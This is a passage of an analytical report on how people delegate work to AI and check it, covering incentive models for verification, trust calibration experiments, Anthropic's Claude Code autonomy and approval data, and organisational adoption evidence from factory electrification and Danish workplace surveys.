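Suppose the AI in the worked example improves from 65% to 90% accuracy. Each minute of checking now finds fewer errors, so the strong checker cuts effort from 0.59 to 0.20 and catches 44% of errors instead of 70%. Although each error is more likely to get through, the AI makes so many fewer that the overall chance of success still rises from 83% to 93%. At about 97% accuracy, the strong checker stops checking altogether.

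A better model can also lower the quality of the final work. For example, suppose a fast worker who is poor at checking spends 1.2 in effort to do a task alone. With a 65% accurate AI, delegating would save that effort but lose 1.4 from lower accuracy, so the worker does the task alone and the employer's utility is about 7.1. At 70% accuracy, the loss shrinks to 0.7, so the worker delegates without checking. The employer's utility falls to 6.2 and doesn't recover until the AI is about 74% accurate.

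Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute describes a similar result from an experiment with recruiters. Researchers randomly gave them an AI with about 75% accuracy, one with about 85%, a near-perfect one or none, and told them which they had. Recruiters with the 75% system outperformed those with the 85% system. They spent more time on each application and verified more of the AI's claims, while recruiters with better AI worked faster and delegated more. The model predicts the drop in checking, but it predicts worse results only if the better system leads people to delegate work they would otherwise have done themselves. The recruiters may therefore also have overestimated the 85% system or stopped paying attention.

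Paying reviewers for accuracy does less to motivate checking as AI improves. Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus *r* for each correct final result, and the AI errs with probability *p*. A little more effort raises the expected bonus by *r* × *p* × (the increase in the chance of catching an error). To keep effort constant, the employer must keep *r* × *p* constant. If a $10 bonus is enough when the AI errs 10% of the time, the employer needs $100 at 1% and $1,000 at 0.1%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that when pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as AI improves. It builds on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who call the problem the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, they found that the pay needed for consistent oversight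 rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable.

Employers can instead pay for the checking itself, if they can tell real checking from scrolling through a document. In the worked example, a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort raises the employer's utility from a weak checker (α = 0.3) from about 6.25 to 6.56, after paying the reward. That is still less than the 6.75 the employer would get without AI.

### Formal and real authority

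Companies often respond to these problems by requiring a person to approve what the AI does. Whether approval gives that person control depends on what they know. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each investigate possible projects. If the superior learns what the projects are worth, she picks the one she prefers. If she doesn't, she approves whatever the subordinate recommends, because picking a project blindly could turn out much worse. The subordinate then has real authority, even though the superior has the right to overrule him.

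The same reasoning explains why supervision fades. Let *B* be the value of the superior's favourite project, *e* the probability that the subordinate is informed, and *a* how closely the subordinate's choices serve her interests, on a scale from 0 to 1. Without investigating, she can expect *a* × *e* × *B*. Finding out for herself is therefore worth

(1 − *a* × *e*) × *B*

If *B* is 10 and *a* is 0.8, investigating is worth 6 when the subordinate is informed half the time but only 2.4 when he is informed 95% of the time. Supervision therefore declines as the subordinate is informed more often, much as checking does in Huang and colleagues' model.

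Overload and urgency also give subordinates real authority. A purchasing manager who has to approve 240 orders from an AI agent in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. If judging an order takes ten minutes, the agent effectively decides most of them. A programmer who approves every command without reading it is an extreme case.

An uninformed approver can sometimes still screen out harmful projects. In one variant of Aghion and Tirole's model, the superior can refuse to approve anything until the subordinate provides verifiable evidence that the project isn't harmful. A manager who doesn't read code can similarly insist on seeing test results. However, Aghion and Tirole's main argument for light supervision doesn't carry over well to AI. Human subordinates put more effort into finding good projects when they expect to be overruled less often, but there is little reason to expect software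 to do so.

### Whether people know the error rate

The worker in Huang and colleagues' model knows how often the AI succeeds. A worker who is wrong about this may choose the wrong workflow. The fast worker with an own cost of 1.2 should work alone when the AI is 65% accurate, but will delegate without checking if she believes it is 70% accurate. Her utility then falls only from 3.3 to 3.1, so she has little reason to correct her belief, but her employer loses more than 2. The worker with an own cost of 2.5 would delegate whenever she believes the AI is more than about 57% accurate, so a small mistake would not change her choice.

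A correct average can mislead someone deciding whether to rely on an AI system. Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, compares such a system to a bridge whose pylons are the tasks it can reliably do. The planks sag between pylons, so longer spans are more dangerous. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If they can cross safely only when that average is under 6 metres, the 5-metre figure would wrongly suggest that the bridge is safe for them. Benchmarks could mislead in the same way if they give equal weight to areas where a system is strong and weak, while users' tasks fall more often in the weak ones. Whether they do depends on how people choose test questions, which Gans's model doesn't measure.

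Knowing where a system fails can be worth as much as being good at checking. Suppose the AI's 65% average consists of 95% accuracy on half the tasks and 35% on the other half. A worker who can tell the two halves apart delegates the first unchecked, for a utility of 7.3, and does the second alone, for 2.0. The average is 4.65, slightly more than the 4.5 that the strong checker got without this knowledge. The employer gets about 9.7, compared with 9.3. Gans argues that learning where a system fails can be slow when tasks vary in many ways.

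### Whether errors are visible

A programmer learns within seconds that a program won't run, while an investor may wait years to learn that a recommendation was bad. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) includes this delay in its formula for the cost of verification, which is the checker's wage multiplied by the time it takes to learn whether the result was good, divided by the checker's experience. Experience lowers the cost because experts can often foresee problems, but experts also earn more. If a senior reviewer has twice a junior's experience and three times the wage, then by this formula her check costs 1.5 times as much.

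Catalini and colleagues define a "runaway risk zone" of tasks that AI can do cheaply but that nobody can afford to check. They also warn against using AI to check AI, because both systems may miss the same errors. Their theoretical paper treats human time and experience as the main limit on checking. Software tests can ease that limit where people can specify in advance what counts as correct.

Weak evidence suggests that people use AI most where they find answers harder to check. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university institute three times over six months. In the last survey, with 23 participants, 74% used AI for a difficult problem, compared with 57% for a simple one and 48% for the most complex. Accuracy fell from 95% on the easiest problem to 48% on the most complex, and participants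 became less confident that they could prove their answers correct. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether AI contributed to the errors.

### Time pressure and the offloading score

Deadlines change the choice even when the AI and the worker stay the same. If the worker in the example has only 0.3 units of time, they cannot do the task alone. The strong checker must stop at an effort of 0.3 and catches 55% of the AI's errors instead of 70%, assuming there is still time to correct them.

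Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, tested the effect of deadlines on 40 experienced freelance developers. Each built a small web application with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. The researchers recorded keystrokes, mouse actions and screenshots, and software converted the recordings into a list of steps. For every step that involved AI, the language model GPT-5.2 then estimated which steps an average person would have needed without it. The offloading score is the share of steps saved:

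(*m* − *n*)/*m*

where *n* is the number of steps the developer took and *m* the estimated number without AI. A developer who took 150 steps instead of an estimated 250 would score 0.4.

The average score was 0.451 with the one-hour limit and 0.308 with the four-hour limit (p = 0.018). Padmakumar and colleagues give the increase as 43%, though these averages imply 46%. Developers with one hour reused AI output directly in 25.6% of their labelled interactions, compared with 11.9% for those with four hours, and rejected it in 15.6%, compared with 22.8%. AI-written code made up 15.2% of the final code with the one-hour limit and 5.2% with the four-hour limit, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.072). Self-reported mental load was almost the same in both groups.

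The experiment mainly tested whether the score works. Padmakumar and colleagues assumed from earlier research that time pressure increases reliance, then treated a higher score under pressure as a sign that the score works. The result therefore can't fully establish both that the score is valid and that pressure increases reliance. The share of steps involving AI, a simpler count, was also higher under pressure (about 16% compared with 10%, p = 0.03), which makes a real effect more likely. Human raters judged over 85% of a sample of the estimated steps plausible, but the estimates still come from a language model.

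A high score also doesn't prove over-reliance. Across all participants, those who offloaded more understood their finished code only slightly less well (a correlation of −0.145). Eleven developers had fairly high scores and understood their code well, and five of them said they had used AI for features they didn't know how to build.

### Who bears the loss

The gap between worker and employer in the worked example arises because success rather than failure is worth 14 to the worker and 26 to the employer. If the worker had the employer's stakes and still bore all the effort, working alone would yield 5.0 and unchecked delegation 4.9, so the worker would no longer delegate without checking. A strong checker with those stakes would raise effort from 0.59 to 0.97 and catch about 80% of errors.

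Giving workers a larger stake in the outcome doesn't always help the employer. Huang and colleagues model a bonus that transfers one unit of the benefit of success from employer to worker. The bonus leaves the employer better off for some combinations of ability and worse off for others, because the employer pays it even when it barely changes the worker's behaviour.

Firms can be in the same position as the worker when somebody else bears part of the damage. Catalini and colleagues argue that competition then makes it profitable for each firm to use unverified AI, while the risk accumulates elsewhere. For example, an insurer that wrongly rejects claims saves money on every customer who doesn't appeal. Such a firm may have little reason to check more carefully unless regulators, courts or customers make the errors expensive.

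### How checking limits the pace

Suppose a lawyer takes an hour to write a memo, so she can write eight in an eight-hour day. If AI drafts the memos, she can finish 48 if each takes her 10 minutes to check, or 12 if each takes 40. A faster AI wouldn't change either number. A more accurate one would save her some corrections, but she would still have to read every memo. To finish many more, she would have to check each memo faster, for example by using links from each claim to the passage that supports it, or leave some memos unread.

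Catalini and colleagues argue that the cost of checking sets the pace of delegation. They use this to explain why the first widely adopted AI systems produced chat replies, images and short pieces of code, which people can judge in seconds. This is plausible, but early models were also better at short outputs than at long projects, so the pattern doesn't show whether easy checking or good performance drove adoption.

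The limit applies only to people who check. In the worked example, the worker with little checking ability delegates immediately, because the effort saved outweighs her share of the expected losses. When checking takes a lot of effort, people who insist on verified work delegate more slowly, while others leave more work unchecked. If the lawyer reads only one memo in five, she can handle five times as many, but whether that is sensible depends on the error rate, which she has to learn from experience.

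## How people's trust in a tool changes with experience

Most people learn how reliable an AI system is by using it, but their trust can fail to match its performance. In experiments, people revise their beliefs too slowly, read too much into errors that look foolish, and carry expectations over from one task to the next. Experience also doesn't lead everyone to delegate more. Heavy users of Anthropic's programming agent let it take more actions without approving each one, but experienced users of Anthropic's chatbot go back and forth with it more, and a panel of US adults became less willing to delegate over ten months. These results may differ partly because the studies measured different behaviour, and because people who keep using a tool differ from those who only try it.

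### Trust and self-confidence

Lee and Moray (1992, 1994) studied how operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant chose between manual and automatic control. The operators' trust fell when faults appeared and recovered gradually. The operators tended to choose automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves.

Reliance on a tool can change while trust in it stays the same. Suppose a bookkeeper expects an AI system to classify 80% of invoices correctly and expects to get 90% right herself. If she cares only about accuracy, she does the work herself. When she takes on a client in an unfamiliar industry and expects to get only 60% of its invoices right, she gives them to the system, though she still expects it to get 80% right.

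In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) ran an experiment with 240 people and a simulated AI system. In each of 7,200 trials, a participant either accepted the AI's output or acted on their own. Participants' beliefs about the AI's accuracy mattered more to this choice than their confidence in themselves. It is unclear whether self-confidence had any separate effect, because Biswas and colleagues report one in their abstract but deny it in their introduction.

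### Calibration

Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Too much trust leads to over-reliance and too little to under-reliance. They use "resolution" to mean how finely trust tracks differences in capability. If someone's trust barely changes when a system gets much better, that trust has low resolution.

Researchers on decision aids now often use a stricter standard, which *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026) describes as accepting advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong, case by case. Suppose a tool is right 80% of the time, and a user who knows this accepts a random 80% of its answers. On average, 16% of the answers will be wrong ones she accepts (0.8 × 0.2), and another 16% will be right ones she rejects. She makes the wrong choice 32% of the time, but would do so only 20% of the time if she accepted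 everything. To do better than that, she has to learn which answers to doubt.

### Abandoning a tool after it errs

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) showed that seeing an algorithm work can make people less willing to use it, an effect that became known as algorithm aversion. Participants in their experiments chose whether to tie their pay to an algorithm's forecasts or to a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform, and so had seen it make mistakes, chose it less often, even when they had also seen it beat the human. In other experiments, however, people preferred advice they thought came from an algorithm.

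People's apparent distrust of algorithms may partly be a reluctance to give up control to anyone. In laboratory experiments on hiring and forecasting, participants also delegated too little to a human agent, even when they knew the agent performed better than they did.

People's trust in a tool also depends on the kind of error it makes. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, argue that people judge an AI system as they would judge a person, a habit they call human projection. Among people, failing an easy task is strong evidence of low ability. Suppose good accountants fail an easy sum 2% of the time and poor ones 30%, while on a hard problem the rates are 60% and 90%. If half of all accountants are good, one who fails the easy sum has a 6% chance of being good (0.02/0.32), compared with 40% for one who fails the hard problem (0.6/1.5). But an AI system may fail at things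 people find easy and succeed at things they find hard, so the same inference can be badly wrong.

Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 school mathematics problems. It answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success had almost no relation to how hard people found each problem. Participants nevertheless expected it to do worse on problems that are harder for people, though the decline they predicted was about half as steep as the one predicted for a person. They also lowered their expectations more after it failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one.

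A second experiment tested whether practice corrects the mistake. Over 60 rounds, 117 participants gave problems to either a human or an AI system and saw whether each answer was right. The human solved 78% of easy problems and 23% of hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants then decided who would answer ten more problems of each type. The best plan, giving the easy problems to the human and the hard ones to the AI, yields 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 if the AI answers everything and 10.1 if the human does.

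Dreyfuss and Raux presented the same AI system to participants in two ways. When it had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants delegated everything to it and 55% found the best plan. When it was presented as a neutral "black box", 15% delegated everything and 73% found the best plan. The human-like presentation thus led more people to assume that a system that succeeds at hard problems must also succeed at easy ones. The groups were small, and the researchers chose success rates that made this mistake likely.

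People can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a good system over errors that reveal little about its overall quality. Dreyfuss and Raux found this outside the laboratory, when they showed 905 current or expecting parents some useless answers from Dewey, a parenting chatbot that usually answers well. For example, a parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or a discussion of baby food. A person could more easily make the first error than the second. Parents who saw errors like the second were less likely to choose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles (39%, compared with 49% of the other parents) and less likely to go on to use it (1.3%, compared with 3.3%).

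### Slow updating across tasks

People can react sharply to a few striking errors, but Biswas and colleagues found that beliefs usually change slowly. Their participants used the same simulated system for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images, and its accuracy differed between tasks. Within a task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction but at about half the rate that Bayes' rule prescribes.

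The Bayesian benchmark represents a person's starting belief as a number of imagined past trials. Suppose a user expects 80% accuracy, as firmly as if she had seen eight successes and two failures, and then sees five successes in ten new tasks. By Bayes' rule, she should now expect (8 + 5)/20, or 65%. If she lowered her estimate by only half as much, she would still expect 72.5%. Slow updating also applies when a model improves, so people who learned what an older system could do may keep underestimating its successor.

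Participants also carried beliefs between tasks. A person who finished one task with an estimate of the AI's accuracy ten points higher than another's typically began the next task three to four points higher. Carrying over some of the belief is sensible if the AI's accuracy on one task predicts its accuracy on the next, but it misleads people otherwise. Biswas and colleagues argue that a rational user would start afresh, which is too strict as a general rule because the same model does all the tasks, and one that misreads contracts may well misread invoices too.

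Repeated use can also raise reliance without improving judgement. *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* describes an experiment in which K. Bauer and colleagues gave people a machine-learning aid for repeated decisions.

In an experiment with a predictive system, participants followed its predictions more and more often and became less likely to override the wrong ones. From this result, *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems* (2026) infers that users of generative AI may gradually start consulting it before thinking a problem through, rather than after. Applying the result to generative AI is a conjecture, since the experiment used a predictive system.

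*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that participants' agreement with the AI rose from 20.9% to 28.5% over four weeks, while their independent reasoning didn't measurably improve.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how programmers supervise Claude Code, an agent the company sells. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval for every action in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

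Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversee the agent but have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in.

The increase in interruptions is weak evidence that experienced users pay closer attention, though they plausibly do. If a user has a 5% chance of interrupting a turn of a given length, the chance is 9.75% for a turn twice as long (1 − 0.95²). Experienced users could therefore produce almost the whole increase by giving the agent longer jobs, without watching each minute more closely. Some may also be stopping actions that they would once have refused at an approval prompt. Not every interruption catches a mistake, either. When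 Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Supervision was also lighter on harder work. For agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the classifier sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none. Approving every step becomes impractical when a job has hundreds of steps, and experienced users may also bring harder jobs.

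### The deployment overhang argument

Anthropic argues from these logs that there is a deployment overhang, a gap between possible and actual autonomy. The argument has three premises:

1. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, so better models can't be the only cause.
2. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. People can therefore step back without getting worse results.
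3. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Yet even the longest turns last about 42 minutes.

The growth in turn length was at the 99.9th percentile, a length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds. The median stayed between 40 and 55 seconds, and nearly every percentile below the 99th was stable, so typical use hardly changed. The smooth growth suggests that habits, ambitions or the product itself mattered as well as the model. But a seven-day average blurs sudden jumps, and Anthropic's daily product improvements could also produce smooth growth. Even if a lack of trust held people back, that doesn't prove that trusting the agent more would have led to better results.

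The measure also depends on who is using the product. Suppose existing users produce a million turns and newcomers add another million, all short. The longest 0.1% of the total is 2,000 turns, all from existing users, so the overall 99.9th percentile falls to the existing users' 99.8th, although nobody has changed their behaviour. The longest turns did shorten after mid-January, while the user base doubled. The same effect would have hidden some of the earlier growth, so existing users may have lengthened their longest turns by more than the published increase.

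The figures from Anthropic's staff don't establish a gap. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 during that period, and a better model would both succeed more often and need less help. Autonomy would rise along with ability if people were keeping pace with the model. The figures are also limited because Claude judged which tasks had succeeded and the staff know the product unusually well.

Comparing five hours with 42 minutes mixes human time with machine time. An agent that does a person's five-hour job in 20 minutes would produce a 20-minute turn, so a 42-minute turn may contain more than a day's human work. METR's tests also involve no human interaction and no real consequences. In practice, few people would leave an agent alone with work it gets wrong half the time unless they could check the result easily. Claude also ends some turns itself. On the most complex tasks, it stops to ask for clarification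 more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic acknowledges that METR's measure and turn length aren't directly comparable.

AI systems can probably handle more autonomy than users give them, but these data don't show how much more. The approval figures are better evidence of this gap, because many new users approve each action by hand while experienced users of the same product let it run. The later growth in task length on OpenAI's Codex could mean that users were closing the gap, or that better models kept raising the limit of what they could handle. To measure the gap, a company could give randomly chosen users more automatic approval, then compare them with other users of the same model on the quality of the work, the time spent and the damage done.

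### Experienced users of the chatbot

*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), the March edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with all other users. The experienced group more often worked through several rounds of revision and was much less likely to give a bare instruction and accept the result. They also used Claude more for work and less for personal questions, and their tasks required more education.

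Experienced users also succeeded more often, by about five percentage points. Among people doing the same narrow kind of task, such as corporate valuation, the difference was about three points, and it was about four after Anthropic also accounted for the model, country and type of use. Claude rated its own conversations for success, so the measure may partly reflect how experienced users write.

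The same programmer could produce both these findings and the approval figures, though the two seem to conflict. Anthropic notes that coding tasks have been moving from the chatbot to automated workflows, including Claude Code. If she once pasted bugs into the chatbot with the instruction "fix this" and now gives them to the agent, her remaining chats will be the ones that need discussion. She will then look more collaborative in the chatbot data and more hands-off in the agent data, while delegating more overall. Nobody has published figures that follow the same people across both products, so this remains a possible explanation.

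### Store managers who moved apart

Averages can hide the fact that some people come to rely on a tool more while others rely on it less. Researchers who followed the delegation decisions of 875 store managers found signs of polarisation. Managers who recognised what the AI could do were very willing to delegate and worked with it more over time, while others reduced its role. The researchers used a statistical method called a hidden Markov model to infer each manager's willingness to delegate, which can't be observed directly, from the sequence of their choices.

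In one account, managers' assessments of the AI shape their willingness to delegate, which in turn shapes their later assessments. This feedback loop can lead managers who started out alike to rely on AI to different degrees. If 875 managers use identical systems that succeed 70% of the time, and each gives up if the first two attempts both fail, about 79 of them (0.3 × 0.3 × 875) will stop through bad luck. Because they no longer use the system, they never see the successes that would change their minds.

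Managers who were more willing to delegate tended to perform better. This doesn't prove that delegating improved their performance, because good managers may be quicker to see when a tool is useful.

### A panel whose willingness fell

Over ten months, more than 1,000 US participants in a six-wave study became less willing to delegate tasks or disclose information to AI systems. WRKdefined's podcast summary, *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Human Reliance on Generative AI*, reports that willingness dropped most for personally meaningful activities, while delegation of professional writing stayed fairly stable. The summary describes this as calibration rather than habituation. Without knowing the size of the changes, it is hard to judge how much people's behaviour would change.

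The design matches a panel run by the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), a German research institute, and the two are probably the same study. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* reports 1,007 people in the panel's first wave and 434 in the last, with waves about two months apart from late 2024 to mid-2025. The panel measured what people said they wanted. IWM's *Database API Reference* lists a five-point scale for comfort with delegating different tasks and a four-point scale for how much help people want with writing. In the first wave, the writing tasks ranged from a work email to a condolence card. People who have learned that AI can write a competent condolence card may still decide that they ought to write it themselves.

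More than half of the participants had dropped out by the last wave, which could by itself lower the average comfort rating. If the 434 who stayed always rated their comfort at 3.0 and the 573 who left had rated it at 3.4, the average would fall from about 3.2 to 3.0 without anyone changing their mind. Comparing only the people who stayed avoids this problem. IWM's *AI Trends Wave5 Survey* also ended early for people who neither used AI nor planned to, which would raise the average by removing some of the least willing from the results.

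### Separating learning from selection

Experienced users may differ from new ones because experience changed them (learning), because different people signed up early (selection), or because those who disliked the tool left (survivorship). Anthropic acknowledges the last two explanations in its Economic Index, since it can't observe people who signed up a year earlier and then stopped using Claude.

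The approval figures have the same weakness. They cover users who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. Suppose 100 of 1,000 newcomers are enthusiasts who auto-approve 40% of their sessions from the start, and the other 900 auto-approve 18%. The average for newcomers is about 20%. If only the enthusiasts reach 750 sessions, the average at that point is 40%, even though no user's approval rate has changed.

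Anthropic already has the data to test whether individual users changed, because it can link Claude Code sessions over time. It could look at the first 50 sessions of users who later reached 750. If they auto-approved about 20% of those early sessions, they came to auto-approve more with experience. If they were already near 40%, the published curve mostly reflects which users kept using the tool.

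Ehrhardt's planned analysis follows the same people and compares each person's trust in one wave with that person's own average, which removes fixed differences between people. But models, prices and news coverage also change over ten months, so a change in someone's trust may have little to do with their experience. Comparing users who joined in different months but have completed the same number of sessions helps separate the effects of practice from those of improvements in the product.

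The clearest way to learn how experience changes trust in a tool is to randomly assign when people get it. For example, a firm could give half of its staff the tool now and the other half six months later. When the second group gets access, any average difference in how the two groups use the tool comes from the first group's experience, provided that few people have left. Experiments such as those by Biswas and colleagues and by Dreyfuss and Raux control what people see, so they are good for showing how beliefs form. But they last minutes or hours, and their participants have little at stake.

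| Evidence | What it measured | Whom it compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code logs | Full automatic approval | Users with few and many sessions | More with experience |
| Economic Index | Style of chatbot conversations | Newer and older accounts | Fewer bare instructions |
| Store managers | Delegation decisions | The same managers over time | Some up, some down |
| Six-wave panel | Stated willingness | A shrinking panel over time | Down, mostly for personal tasks |
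| Bauer and colleagues | Following a decision aid | The same people over rounds | More with experience |

### Whether the findings conflict

These results mostly don't contradict one another, because they concern different decisions. *AI, Take the Wheel*, by Gor, Sung and colleagues, distinguishes delegating a task before seeing any output from deciding whether to adopt an answer one has seen. Automatic approval is the first kind of decision, and revising a chatbot's draft is closer to the second. A person can become more willing to delegate while also becoming more critical of the answers they see. The panel's questions also covered private life, where people may want something other than a better result.

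People's stated willingness to delegate is a poor guide to what they do. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals spend half an hour on a data-science task with an AI agent. How willing people said they were to delegate was only weakly related to how involved they stayed. What they delegated was closely related to how much of the task they finished and how well they understood it. With 20 participants the estimates are rough, but the caution about stated willingness applies widely, because most research on delegating decisions to AI examines intentions or self-reported use, according to *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026).

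Ma and colleagues also found that experts more often broke the problem down and examined the agent's output, while novices more often handed over substantial decisions. Experience with the work and experience with the tool can thus have opposite effects on how much people delegate. A programmer with 750 sessions may let an agent run because she has learned where it fails and can test its code in seconds, while a newcomer to data science may do so because he can't tell what is wrong with the result. Anthropic expects the move away from step-by-step approval to be slower in fields such as law, medicine and finance, where checking an answer can take as much expertise as producing it.

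## What speeds or slows the handover in organisations

Two people who know a model equally well may hand over very different amounts of work because they have different employers, use different products and answer to different rules. The best evidence on employers comes from Denmark, where 41% of workers in AI-exposed occupations had used a chatbot at work by late 2024 if their employer did nothing to promote it, compared with 93% if their employer encouraged use, supplied a chatbot and offered training. Product design also matters, since people leave more decisions to an Anthropic model in a coding agent than to the same model in a chat window. There is less evidence on legal duties and workers' wishes. Researchers disagree about whether such influences will make the handover take decades, or whether competition and cheaper, more capable agents will soon outweigh them.

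### Electric motors in factories built for steam

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared computers, which had yet to raise measured productivity, with electric motors, which had taken decades to do so. According to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999), electricity supplied just over 50% of the power used in US manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing output relative to inputs of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929.

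Factories built for steam or water power used heavy shafts and belts to carry that power to the machines. At first, owners kept this equipment and added electric motors, each turning a section of shaft that drove a group of machines. The larger gains came when they gave every machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines on one floor in the order of the work, and rewire one department without stopping the whole plant.

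David and Wright attribute the delay in switching from steam to electricity largely to old plants that were still serviceable. Suppose an old steam plant costs $80 a unit to run, while a new electric plant would cost $65 a unit to run, plus $25 a unit to repay the cost of building it. The owner of the old plant saves money by keeping it, because $80 is less than $90. A newcomer, who has to build a plant either way, would choose electricity, because a new steam plant would cost $80 + $25 = $105 a unit.

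Owners had other reasons to rebuild in the 1920s. Electricity had become much cheaper, and after mass immigration from Europe ended, industrial wages were 50% to 70% higher relative to prices than a decade earlier. The history therefore doesn't imply any fixed delay for AI.

An accounts team that pastes invoices into a chatbot one at a time resembles the factory with a motor on its old shafts, because the team's forms, approvals and handoffs stay the same. To let an agent settle routine invoices, the firm has to give it access to the ledger, write down the exceptions that experienced clerks know by heart, and decide who reviews what. That takes work, but it doesn't require a new building. An employee can also start using a chatbot without asking anyone, whereas a mill worker couldn't do that with a motor.

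### Investment that the accounts miss

According to *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018), a useful technology can appear to lower productivity at first because firms have to redesign processes, train staff and build up managerial experience, but accountants rarely record the valuable results as assets.

Suppose a firm of 100 people normally produces 100 units a year. Ten of them spend a year reorganising the work around AI, so output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the ten people have built something of value. The next year all 100 return to normal work and produce 115 units. The whole increase would appear in official figures as higher productivity, although part of it is a return on the earlier year's investment. Measured productivity is therefore too low at first and too high later, and a plot of this error over time is shaped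 roughly like a J.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate the hidden assets by looking for firms whose stock-market value exceeds that of their recorded assets. In the version published in 2021, they calculate that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official measures once they count the intangible assets that go with computers and software. The method depends on investors valuing those assets correctly, but share prices can also reflect market power or optimism.

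The early dip in productivity may be a real loss as well as an accounting error. Using US Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that manufacturers' productivity fell at first after they adopted industrial AI, then rose. It also found signs of adjustment costs, including more unfinished goods. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8% of plants used any AI by 2021. Plants most often cited cost and the lack of a suitable use as barriers, followed by a lack of expertise. These data predate chatbots, and a factory's adjustment costs are probably higher than those of an office that starts using a writing tool. The data may be a better guide to what happens when a firm rebuilds a process around agents.

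### What Danish employers changed

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark to survey workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, teachers, lawyers and software developers. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered the late-2024 round, and the researchers linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. They reported that chatbot users saved an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Benefits such as time savings, quality and creativity were 10% to 40% greater where employers encouraged use.

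A revised analysis separates the employer's measures. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, compared similar workers in the same occupations:

| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Supplied a chatbot only | 57% |
| Offered training only | 69% |
| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily chatbot use was 7% with no measures, 18% with encouragement alone and 28% with encouragement, training and a company chatbot. Encouragement costs almost nothing, yet it went with more use than a chatbot the company pays for. Many chatbots are free, so employees may lack permission rather than access. Reported gains were also smaller where employers offered training and chatbots without encouragement. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that these employers may be trying to prevent misuse.

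The comparison could understate how much encouragement helps, because encouragement also brings in people with less to gain. In a hypothetical office of 100 people, 40 use a chatbot without encouragement and save 2 hours a week each. With encouragement, they save 2.5 hours each, and another 36 people start using it and save 1 hour each. The total weekly saving rises from 80 hours to 136, but the average per user falls from 2 hours to about 1.8.

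The estimate could also overstate the effect of employers' policies, since these weren't adopted at random. Firms with keen staff may be more likely to encourage use, and staff may report the benefits they know their managers want. The results held when Humlum and Vestergaard accounted for firms' age, size and productivity and for workers' detailed tasks. They also cite an experiment by Dillon and colleagues that offered Microsoft's Copilot to randomly chosen workers and found that uptake depended heavily on the firm. The workplace therefore probably has an effect, though its size is uncertain.

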